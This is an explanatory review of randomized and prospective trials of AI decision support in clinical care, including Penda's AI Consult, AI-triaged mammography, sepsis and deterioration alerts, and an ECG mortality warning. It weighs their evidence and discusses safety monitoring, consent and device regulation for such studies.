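The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated 918 (92%) definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 (4%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232.

The panel considered the clinician's choice to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of those cases they acted on only part of the advice or none of it. Since the panel thought most of the advice was good, the main problem seems to have been that clinicians neglected correct advice rather than blindly trusted wrong advice. This could help explain why patients did not clearly benefit, although some alerts may have concerned gaps in the notes that made no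 difference to treatment.

The review does not measure how often the tool missed something dangerous, because the panel did not examine visits with green or yellow results. In the 2025 study, three of the safety reports were about patients for whom the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, including one who received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

The trial also does not prove that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Its abstract calls AI assistance "safe", and the independent reviewers found no hospitalization or death that it had caused. But the confidence interval for those events includes a near doubling of the odds. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety, because they had not set in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable.

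### Who built the tool, who paid and how old the model was

Penda built AI Consult with the company that supplies its medical record system, and OpenAI provided free computing credits and technical advice. OpenAI also paid for the 2025 study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and helped with the analysis and writing. The trial was more independent because the Gates Foundation funded it, PATH sponsored it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. However, two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems in other countries.

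These interests are a reason to look closely at the 2025 results, but the trial's results were similar. In both studies, the notes improved and patients' health did not clearly change. The studies differed mostly in their headlines, which reported fewer errors in 2025 and no significant effect on patients in 2026.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial was published. Penda had chosen it partly for its speed, because advice from a slower, more capable model might arrive after the clinician had decided. By July 2025, OpenAI had models that did better on health questions. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

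A newer model might catch more errors and raise fewer unhelpful alerts, which could also make clinicians more willing to follow them. But clinicians in the trial fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, even though nine in ten were already safe and appropriate. A better model would have limited effect if clinicians kept responding this way.

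## What live trials in other fields of medicine have found

AI Consult improved clinicians' notes but had no clear effect on patients' health. Trials in other fields of medicine have had more varied results, and a few have reported fewer deaths. The AI's role also differs between trials. It may determine how many doctors read a scan, warn staff that a patient is in danger, or tell doctors afterwards what they left out.

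### How often trials report success

Most published trials of medical AI report favourable results. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 randomized trials from January 2018 to November 2023 in which an AI tool influenced how a clinical team managed its patients. The main outcome improved significantly in 65 of them. Another five were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, and all five succeeded. In total, 70 of the 86 trials (81%) had favourable results.

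| Main outcome | Trials | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| Care management | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Clinical decision making | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Diagnostic yield is how often doctors find what they are looking for, such as adenomas during colonoscopy. Care management includes measures like the share of time a patient's blood sugar stays within the target range. Some trials succeeded on measures other than detection, but more than half of the trials measured how well doctors or software detected disease, not what happened to patients afterwards.

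The 81% also comes from a narrow set of trials. Gastroenterology accounts for 37 of the 86, and four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of those 37. Most trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients, too few to detect a change in deaths. Han and colleagues warn that trials with disappointing results may not have been published. AI also did not reliably save time. Of the 52 trials that measured time, the work went significantly faster with AI in 18 and significantly slower in 13.

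In a newer review, Wang and Baiocchi found 149 medical trials of algorithmic assistance. Their review was not limited to live care, so comparing this number with the earlier 86 would exaggerate the growth in live trials.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

Sweden's MASAI trial, in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, is one of the largest live trials of medical AI. It also followed participants long enough to find out which cancers the screening had missed.

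In the trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images themselves before turning on the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

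*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years.

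| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers matter more for safety because they include cancers that a single reader missed and a second might have caught. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with two readers. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target.

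That result rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish a decrease. Yet the press release, carried by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

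Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may allow gentler treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many were harmless, because detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one.

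The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional cancers found with AI were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the others were in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue, and the lowest grade of these, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Among the invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, with 100 found with AI and 67 without it. If earlier detection helps, large tumours should become rarer. Including those found at screening and between screenings, there were 82 tumours over 2 cm with AI and 96 without it. This difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

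Radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests. The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, 655 in all, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms down. The recall rate shows that radiologists did not simply obey the software, but it does not show how often they were right, which would require a count of later cancers among the women they did not recall.

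The trial compares two complete ways of reading mammograms, so the difference can be attributed to the AI procedure as a whole, but not to the scores, the marks or the choice of one reader or two. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, as may have happened to the colonoscopy doctors in Poland, the AI would look better than it is.

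The radiologists may also have improved with practice. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall, which implies an increase of more than 50% among the later women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI's scores and came to trust them, although the later women had too few cancers to rule out chance.

### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

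Sepsis must be treated quickly, so the value of a sepsis alert depends on what staff do in the next few hours. In a prospective study, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis, summarized in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than the rest.

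The comparison measures a patient outcome, death, but it is weak evidence about the AI. Every patient in it had an alert, so it measures the benefit of a prompt response, not of having the system. Prompt responses also weren't assigned at random, so mortality could differ even if they had no effect. Suppose they have none. Of 2,000 patients, half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 40% in the second, mortality will be 13.3% after a prompt confirmation and 17.5% otherwise. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but a doctor's hesitation over a puzzling patient often isn't recorded.

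The FDA has since cleared TREWS, and HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) repeats the mortality claim in its title.

Randomized trials better show what sepsis alerts achieve, and most find faster treatment. In a Thai hospital trial included in the same systematic review, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another trial, with 598 emergency patients, the record system flagged possible sepsis and notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

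The second trial measured a patient outcome and found a benefit, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit came from the flag and how much from the pharmacist. The pharmacist may well have been more important, because after a busy doctor gets a warning, someone still has to order, prepare and deliver the drug.

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial in which automated pages alerted doctors when patients with suspected sepsis were at risk of not getting the recommended treatment within three hours. More patients got the treatment on time when doctors were paged, but about 8% died in each arm. The trial was too small to tell whether the extra care saved lives. Doctors also stopped antibiotics early in many of these patients, and cultures often grew no bacteria, which suggests that many never had sepsis and so could not have benefited from faster treatment.

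*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024) describes a stepped wedge trial of a sepsis alert on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple bedside score, not AI. It ran silently on each ward until a randomly chosen date, when staff began to see it. Doctors ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids for patients with an alert, and fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the analysis had to separate the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

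A fixed rule can apparently save lives if staff respond to it. So when a trial finds that an AI alert works better than no alert, the benefit may come from interrupting staff and getting them to respond, and a much simpler system might have done as well. To find out what the machine learning adds, researchers would have to compare the AI alert with a rule-based one.

### An alert that passes on nurses' concern

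CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, estimates risk from patterns in nurses' behavior, which most such systems do not use. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require. The model detects these patterns, updates each patient's risk every hour, and shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that the whole care team sees. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and hospitals kept their existing procedures for responding when a patient's condition worsens.

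Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, assigned 74 units at four US hospitals either to show the system's icon or not. The trial included 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

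| Event | With the icon | Without it | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so a ratio of 0.64 means deaths occurred at about two-thirds of the usual rate. Patients also went home sooner. The 2024 preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its averages of 6.6 and 7.2 days imply about 8%.

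CONCERN passes clinicians' suspicions on to other people, whereas the early Epic sepsis model's alerts partly repeated what doctors already suspected. A nurse may be uneasy about a patient for hours before the doctor who can order a transfer learns of it. The extra transfers fit this account, and Rossetti and colleagues attribute the lives saved to earlier intensive care.

This is the strongest result among the hospital alerts, though the size of the benefit is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. NEJM Journal Watch estimates one death avoided for every 250 patients, based on raw death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it. But 12 of the units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with nine of the units with it, and intensive care patients are more likely to die. The adjusted ratio accounts for this difference and implies about one death avoided for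 every 300 patients.

The way the researchers counted deaths is a larger concern. They counted only each patient's first event, so someone who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. An alert that led to more transfers could therefore lower the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone. This can't explain the whole result. After adjusting for group size, the units with the icon had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so even if every extra transfer had ended in death, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

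Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order, or who moved to comfort care, before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders with more families, some dying patients would have been excluded from one group but not the other. Counting every death, whatever preceded it, would avoid both problems.

### A warning from the electrocardiogram

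*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial involving 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI model read patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and sent doctors a warning when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

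Death from any cause is one of the clearest patient outcomes a trial can measure, because it does not depend on anyone's notes or judgement. The benefit was seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, though the interval only just excludes no effect.

The researchers also had AI readings for control patients, whose doctors got no warning, so they could compare high-risk patients in both groups. Those in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart-related causes, compared with 2.4% of those in the control group. The hazard ratio of 0.07 implies a very large benefit, but its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.56, which suggests that very few such deaths occurred. The true benefit for this group is probably smaller.

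As with CONCERN, the doctor had to decide what was wrong and what to do about it, because the warning gave only a risk of death. The lower mortality in the trial is attributable to the warnings, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully know how the warnings worked. Doctors may have found a particular heart problem sooner, or just watched these patients more closely.

### A language model that checks sepsis care

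AI Consult comments while the patient is still in the clinic. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two emergency departments in San Diego in which a language model instead reviewed what doctors had done. US hospitals must report how often they give patients with severe sepsis a set list of tests and treatments on time, a measure called SEP-1. Working this out from the records by hand is slow and expensive. In the trial, the model did it and sent doctors feedback when each patient was discharged.

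In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 66 doctors to receive AI feedback or not. Over about seven months, the doctors treated 301 eligible patients. Care complied with SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care, for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other group. Experts agreed with the model's assessments 92% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in intensive care admissions or in deaths within 30 days.

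Feedback at discharge can improve the care of the doctor's next patient, or improve the record, but it comes too late to change the current patient's treatment, so it is not decision support in the usual sense. Most of the difference came from one item, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which was missing for 13.2% of patients in the control group and 1.7% in the feedback group. Boussina and colleagues describe this item as sensitive to documentation. A doctor who learned to write down why a patient should not have the fluid could raise the score without treating anyone differently.

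The feedback group also had more patients, 180 compared to 121 in the other group. A physician who rated the study for an evidence service at McMaster University pointed out that doctors knew which group they were in, and that this could have influenced which patients they selected. Alternatively, some doctors may have worked more shifts.

The trial found no difference in deaths, but it was too small to reliably detect anything less than a large effect. If 15% of the control patients had died, the feedback would have had to cut deaths to about 5% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Allowing for clustering by doctor would make the required reduction even larger.

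### Certified software that saved time

In September 2026, news reports described ALLIANCE, a randomized trial in which certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. The trial used written cases, so it wasn't a live evaluation, but it is still useful because it had a control group that many such experiments lack.

The software, Prof. Valmed, uses a language model and has had the European Union's CE mark, which permits its sale for medical use, since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway used published case reports to diagnose three patients who had rare inflammatory diseases. Each physician first gave an answer without help. Half then used Prof. Valmed, while the others could use anything except a language model, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. Yesil Science's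 *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the physicians' accuracy before they had help.

| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points among doctors who used the software, but it rose just as much in the control group, where doctors used a search engine or a medical reference. This adds to the suspicion that part of the gain with CORA in the dermatology study came from doctors looking at a case a second time.

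Prof. Valmed alone also got 33.3% right, so doctors could not have learned much from it about these cases. Because there were only three cases, the result depended heavily on whether the software could diagnose any one of them. The ten-point advantage in the top three was not statistically significant.

Average confidence among physicians using the software rose from 39% to 57%, but only a third of their leading diagnoses were correct. The researchers warn of over-reliance. However, confidence also rose in the control group, with no significant difference between the groups, so the trial does not show that the AI caused the overconfidence. It does show that the software saved almost two minutes per case. The software had CE marking, but a product can meet the rules for sale without making its users more accurate.

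### When better decisions become better outcomes

These trials found changes in care much more often than clear benefits to patients. The table includes the rule-based sepsis alert because it helps separate the effect of responding to an alert from the effect of the AI.

| Tool | What changed in care | What changed for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography AI | More cancers found with fewer readings | Interval cancers not clearly fewer |
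| Nurse-based warning (CONCERN) | More transfers to intensive care | Fewer recorded deaths |
| ECG warning | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Fewer deaths |
| Rule-based sepsis alert | More tests and fluids | Fewer deaths in hospital |
| Language model feedback on sepsis | Better compliance with a quality measure | No clear difference |
| AI Consult | Better notes | No clear difference |

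The three tools associated with fewer deaths all flagged hospital patients who might die within days or weeks, and staff nearby could examine, treat or move those patients at once. The tools brought attention to patients sooner, in a setting where delay is dangerous, but did not tell doctors what to prescribe. AI Consult gave far more specific advice, but to clinicians whose patients mostly recover whatever the clinician does.

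Trial size is a competing explanation. The CONCERN trial included 60,893 hospital stays, and the ECG trial included 15,965 patients. If the ECG warning's true effect matches the trial's estimate, a trial the size of AI Consult's (9,347 patients) would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. Some of the tools in the bottom rows may therefore help patients, but by too little for their trials to detect. Trials that found a benefit may also have overstated it, since results that only just reach statistical significance tend to do so.

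Better decisions may fail to help patients for several reasons. Part of the improvement may be in the records rather than in care, as with the sepsis feedback. The improvement may also be too small to matter, as when antibiotics arrive four minutes sooner. Or doctors may find more disease that would not have harmed the patient. It is not yet known whether this is true of the tiny growths that AI finds in colonoscopy and some of the extra cancers found in MASAI.

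It can also be unclear whether a change in a process outcome is good or bad. Units with CONCERN sent more patients to intensive care and recorded fewer deaths, whereas in the 2024 study of another deterioration alert, patients just above the threshold had fewer escalations of care. More transfers may mean that staff are rescuing patients earlier or that they are overreacting, and researchers can tell which only from the patients' outcomes.

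Time saved is ambiguous in the same way. Swedish radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings, which Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, argues could shorten waiting times (AJMC, 2026). Patients will benefit if the radiologists spend those hours on biopsies and follow-up examinations, but not if the clinic employs fewer radiologists and waiting times stay the same.

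## How patients and clinicians are protected while the study runs

A silent trial mainly puts patients' privacy at risk, because nobody treating them sees the AI's output, but a wrong recommendation in a live study can injure someone the same day. Researchers therefore have to watch for harm during a live study and be able to switch the tool off. They also have to decide whether patients must agree to take part, and who is responsible if the AI's advice hurts one of them.

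*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a three-stage ethics review, used at several academic medical centres, in which oversight increases with the AI's influence on patient care. Studies of old records without names can often get a quick review if they don't affect anyone's treatment. Researchers who want to go beyond this kind of work must apply again.

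### Four ways that advice can harm

| What goes wrong | Example | What researchers need to record |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows wrong advice, or takes silence as reassurance | The tool suggests an unsuitable drug, or gives no warning about one | The advice, the decision, and an independent judgement of both |
| The clinician ignores right advice | She dismisses a warning about low oxygen | Whether the warning appeared, what she did, and why |
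| The tool delays or distracts | Patients wait while she deals with alerts | Visit and waiting times, including for patients without alerts |
| An alert sets off unnecessary care | A false alarm leads to a scan or antibiotics | Tests and treatments in both arms, and what the tests found |

If a doctor ignores good advice from the tool, the patient may be no worse off than if the tool did not exist. But the tool contributes to the harm if the doctor learned to dismiss its warnings because of false alarms, or if staff dropped an older safety check because they expected the tool to catch problems.

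Researchers also need to know whether clinicians saw a warning. Korom and colleagues report that when the infant with low oxygen died in Penda's 2025 study, the system did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged its red alerts, so it is unclear whether the clinician ignored the warning or never saw it.

Delay can harm people who never had an alert. In the same study, clinicians with the tool spent about three extra minutes on each visit, which would add about an hour over 20 patients. The extra time may help the patient being seen, but everyone in the waiting room waits longer. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening system in Thailand that disrupted nurses' work because it rejected photographs taken in poor light and timed out on slow internet connections.

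### Detecting harm

The simplest method is to ask staff to report problems. Any Penda employee can file a patient safety report, and staff filed 12 during the 2025 study, about 3 per 10,000 visits. In the later randomized trial, research assistants phoned patients twice, and Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospitalizations and deaths, about 34 per 10,000 patients. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the staff reports covered errors and near misses, while the trial counted every serious event whatever its cause. Even so, researchers who rely on staff reports will probably miss much of the harm, particularly when a patient goes to another hospital or dies at home.

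Someone then has to judge what part the AI played. Seven of Penda's 12 reports came from the group with the tool. In three of the seven, the AI had given a useful warning that the clinician did not see or follow. In another three, it had failed to suggest anything safer, and in the last, the problem was limited notes or history. Sorting reports this way helps identify what to fix, because unheeded warnings call for a better display or more training, while a failure to warn calls for changes to the model or its instructions.

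Experts can also review a sample of the AI's outputs, as long as the sample includes visits in which the tool raised no concern. If the tool misses something dangerous in one of every 1,000 such visits, reviewers must read about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. They can find misses more efficiently by also reviewing the visits of patients who later came back or went to hospital.

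Overall figures can hide harm to a small group. The randomized trial analysed 9,347 patients, but only 136 were over 55. At the trial's average failure rate, about three of those 136 would have had treatment failure, too few to show whether the tool harmed older patients. Leaving vulnerable patients out protects them during the study, but then nobody learns whether the tool is safe for them.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had a doctor watch every conversation. Their system, Google's AMIE, took histories from 100 patients by text chat before urgent care visits in Boston. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose primary language was not English. One of seven trained physicians followed each chat on a shared screen and had to interrupt in any of these situations:

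- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

None of the 100 chats met these criteria, though with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After each chat, the physician also spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The result therefore applies to AMIE with a doctor correcting it, and is only weak evidence about AMIE alone. That much supervision would be impractical for 10,000 patients.

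### Deciding when to stop

Large trials usually have an independent data and safety monitoring board, which can review the results while the study is running and advise whether to continue. In the Penda trial, the researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

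Agweyu and colleagues set no formal rules for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because it advised clinicians rather than managing patients itself. This reason is weak, because such rules exist to keep control patients from going without a tool that clearly works, and those patients lose just as much if the tool only advises.

Rules for stopping a study because of harm also have limits. Suppose that 0.4% of patients normally go into hospital or die within two weeks, roughly the rate in the Penda trial. Researchers would then expect two such events among the first 500 patients in the AI arm. If they agree to pause the study at six events, they will pause it for a harmless tool less than 2% of the time. But the same rule will catch a tool that triples the risk only about 55% of the time, and one that doubles it only about 21% of the time. Because an early review can detect a very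 large increase in harm but will often miss a moderate one, the board also needs faster signals, such as how often reviewers judge the advice dangerous.

Researchers can also decide in advance to switch the tool off if replies become too slow, alerts stop displaying or the supplier changes the model. They need a plan for what happens next, because clinicians who have come to rely on the tool may do worse without it.

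Running the tool in a control arm but hiding its output from clinicians creates a dilemma, as the death of the young adult with chest pain in Penda's 2025 study shows. If researchers read the hidden alerts as they arrive and phone the clinic, they may save a patient, but that patient no longer gets the care the control arm is meant to measure. As a compromise, researchers can agree beforehand on a short list of findings so dangerous that a reviewer must pass them on, and analyze those patients in their original arm. Penda avoided the problem in its randomized trial by disabling the tool for control clinicians.

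### Clinicians as participants

Vasey and colleagues concluded after long discussion that the users of a decision support system are participants in a study of it, because researchers collect data about them, such as their satisfaction and their reasons for not following the system's advice. Researchers should therefore normally ask clinicians for consent, and clinicians should be able to refuse.

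In the randomized trial, clinical officers gave written consent before enrolling. The researchers excluded 570 visits in which a patient had agreed to take part but saw a clinician who had not. For the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues report that they asked clinicians for written consent only for an anonymous survey, although the main results came from the clinicians' notes and their responses to alerts. The research team received this data without clinicians' names, but Penda's leaders could see how each clinician was doing.

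Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer wants. In a US pilot of software that drafts clinical notes, run partly in response to a labour union's concerns, participation was "optional and not required as a condition of employment", according to *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*. Relying on volunteers could bias the results, however, because they may like new technology more than their colleagues do and make the tool look better than it would in general use.

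Performance data can also pressure clinicians to obey the software. Penda may have created this pressure by showing clinicians how their "left in red" rates compared with their peers'. By the end of the 2025 study, at least a tenth of clinicians with the tool left no visits in red, which could reflect excellent care or reluctance to disagree with the software. Reviewers in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who wants a perfect score must sometimes follow bad advice or reword her notes until the alert goes away. It would be fairer to have reviewers judge a sample of the alerts she rejected.

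Before a study starts, clinicians should know who will see their individual results and whether managers may use them in appraisals or discipline. An ethics committee can ask the employer to keep research data out of personnel files, except data about conduct that endangers patients.

### Patients' consent and the "quality improvement" label

Researchers normally need each patient's consent to test unproven care. In the randomized trial, research assistants asked for written consent before the consultation. They told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but did not tell them which arm of the trial they were in. Adolescents gave their own agreement in addition to a guardian's consent.

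US ethics boards can waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm patients' rights or welfare. Since January 2024, an FDA rule has allowed the same waiver for studies the agency regulates. The waiver matters most when researchers randomize whole wards or clinicians, because an alert on a ward's shared screen affects every patient there, including those who would have refused consent.

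Boards also waive consent for studies that look back at a tool already in use. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports such a study at Korean hospitals, whose boards waived consent because the researchers only analysed routine data. The waiver covered the use of patients' records, but the greater risk to patients came from the hospitals' earlier decision to start using the tool.

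Penda's two studies of nearly the same tool, only four days apart, had very different consent arrangements:

| | 2025 study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Described as | Quality improvement | Clinical trial |
| Ethics committee approval | Yes | Yes, from the same committee |
| What patients agreed to | General use of their data for research, and follow-up calls | Taking part in the trial |
| Eligible but without consent | 11,664 of 52,409 visits (22%) | 322 of 10,913 patients (3%) |
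| What clinicians agreed to in writing | The survey | Taking part in the trial |
| Safety oversight | Penda's reporting system | Independent monitoring board |

For the 2025 study, the committee accepted Penda's general consent form because patients got the same care they would have had in the rollout anyway, and because the researchers used routine data without patients' names. Patients who did not sign kept their records out of the research, but the form, as Korom and colleagues describe it, did not let patients choose whether their clinician used the AI.

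There is a good argument for this approach. Clinics routinely change their software without asking patients, and giving a tool to half the clinicians first is safer than giving it to all of them at once. If clinics need everyone's consent to compare the two groups but not to give the tool to every clinician, some will skip the comparison.

The argument against it is that the rollout looked much like research. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* contrasts quality improvement, which usually refines established care for local patients at minimal risk, with research, which often tests unproven care to add to general knowledge. Penda kept adjusting the tool, as quality improvement teams do. But it assigned clinicians at random, and the tool's benefits were unproven. The resulting paper, funded by the company that made the model, included lessons for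 health systems elsewhere.

The label is therefore a poor guide to how much protection patients need. Penda's study still needed ethics review despite the label, whereas the US note-drafting pilot had none because the organization classed it as performance improvement. That may be reasonable for software that drafts notes, but when a tool gives unproven advice about diagnosis or treatment, someone outside the organization should review the plan, whatever it is called. Consent requirements can then depend on the risk. A notice and a chance to object may be enough for a reminder about missing vital signs, but not for a tool whose errors could delay urgent treatment or lead to surgery.

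### Rules for testing an unapproved device

In the United States, the rules depend on whether the software is legally a device. Covington explains that some decision support software is not. If the software is a device, the federal regulation *§ 812.2 Applicability* (eCFR) covers clinical studies of its safety and effectiveness. The exceptions include certain non-invasive diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm by an established method.

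The main question is whether the device poses a "significant risk". University of Arizona's *Abbreviated Investigational Device Exemption Requirements* (2021) lists the criteria. The criterion most relevant to decision support covers a device that is both substantially important in diagnosing or treating disease and could seriously endanger a participant. The company or researcher sponsoring the study makes the first assessment. The ethics board can disagree, and the FDA's decision is final, according to Michigan State University.

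A sponsor needs FDA approval before starting a study of a significant-risk device. For other devices, no FDA application is needed, but Penn State's *Abbreviated IDE* notes that the rules on ethics approval, consent, labelling, monitoring, records and promotion still apply. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* points out that an ethics board may have concerns about over-reliance, hallucinations or model updates even when the software is not a device.

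The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into risk classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The table covers studies that a company runs to get a device approved for sale.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk software | Ethics board approval, with no FDA application | Application to the national authority. The study can usually start once the authority has validated it, unless an ethics committee objects |
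| Higher-risk software | Approval from the FDA and an ethics board | Authorization from the national authority, normally within 45 days, and no ethics committee objection |
| Patients' consent | Required, but a board can waive it for minimal-risk studies | Required, with an exception for emergencies but none for minimal risk in general |

National law adds requirements for EU studies with other purposes, such as academic research. If a product is already on sale and researchers test it within its approved use, the sponsor must notify the authority only if participants undergo additional invasive or burdensome procedures. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, so these details may change.

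Some countries' medical device rules do not cover this software. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its authority, which left the ethics committee, the county and research authorities, and the monitoring board to oversee the trial.

### Changing the AI during the study

Vasey and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether researchers may modify an AI system partway through a study. The argument for keeping the same version throughout is that people need to know which system the result describes. If one version raises correct decisions by 2 percentage points and its replacement raises them by 10, a trial that uses each for half its patients will show an average gain of 6 points, which isn't the effect of either version. An update can also introduce a new danger after the monitoring board has reviewed the old version.

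Keeping the same version throughout a study is harder when another company runs the model. Agweyu and colleagues state that they used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed in the early weeks, or the date is a mistake, perhaps for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o.

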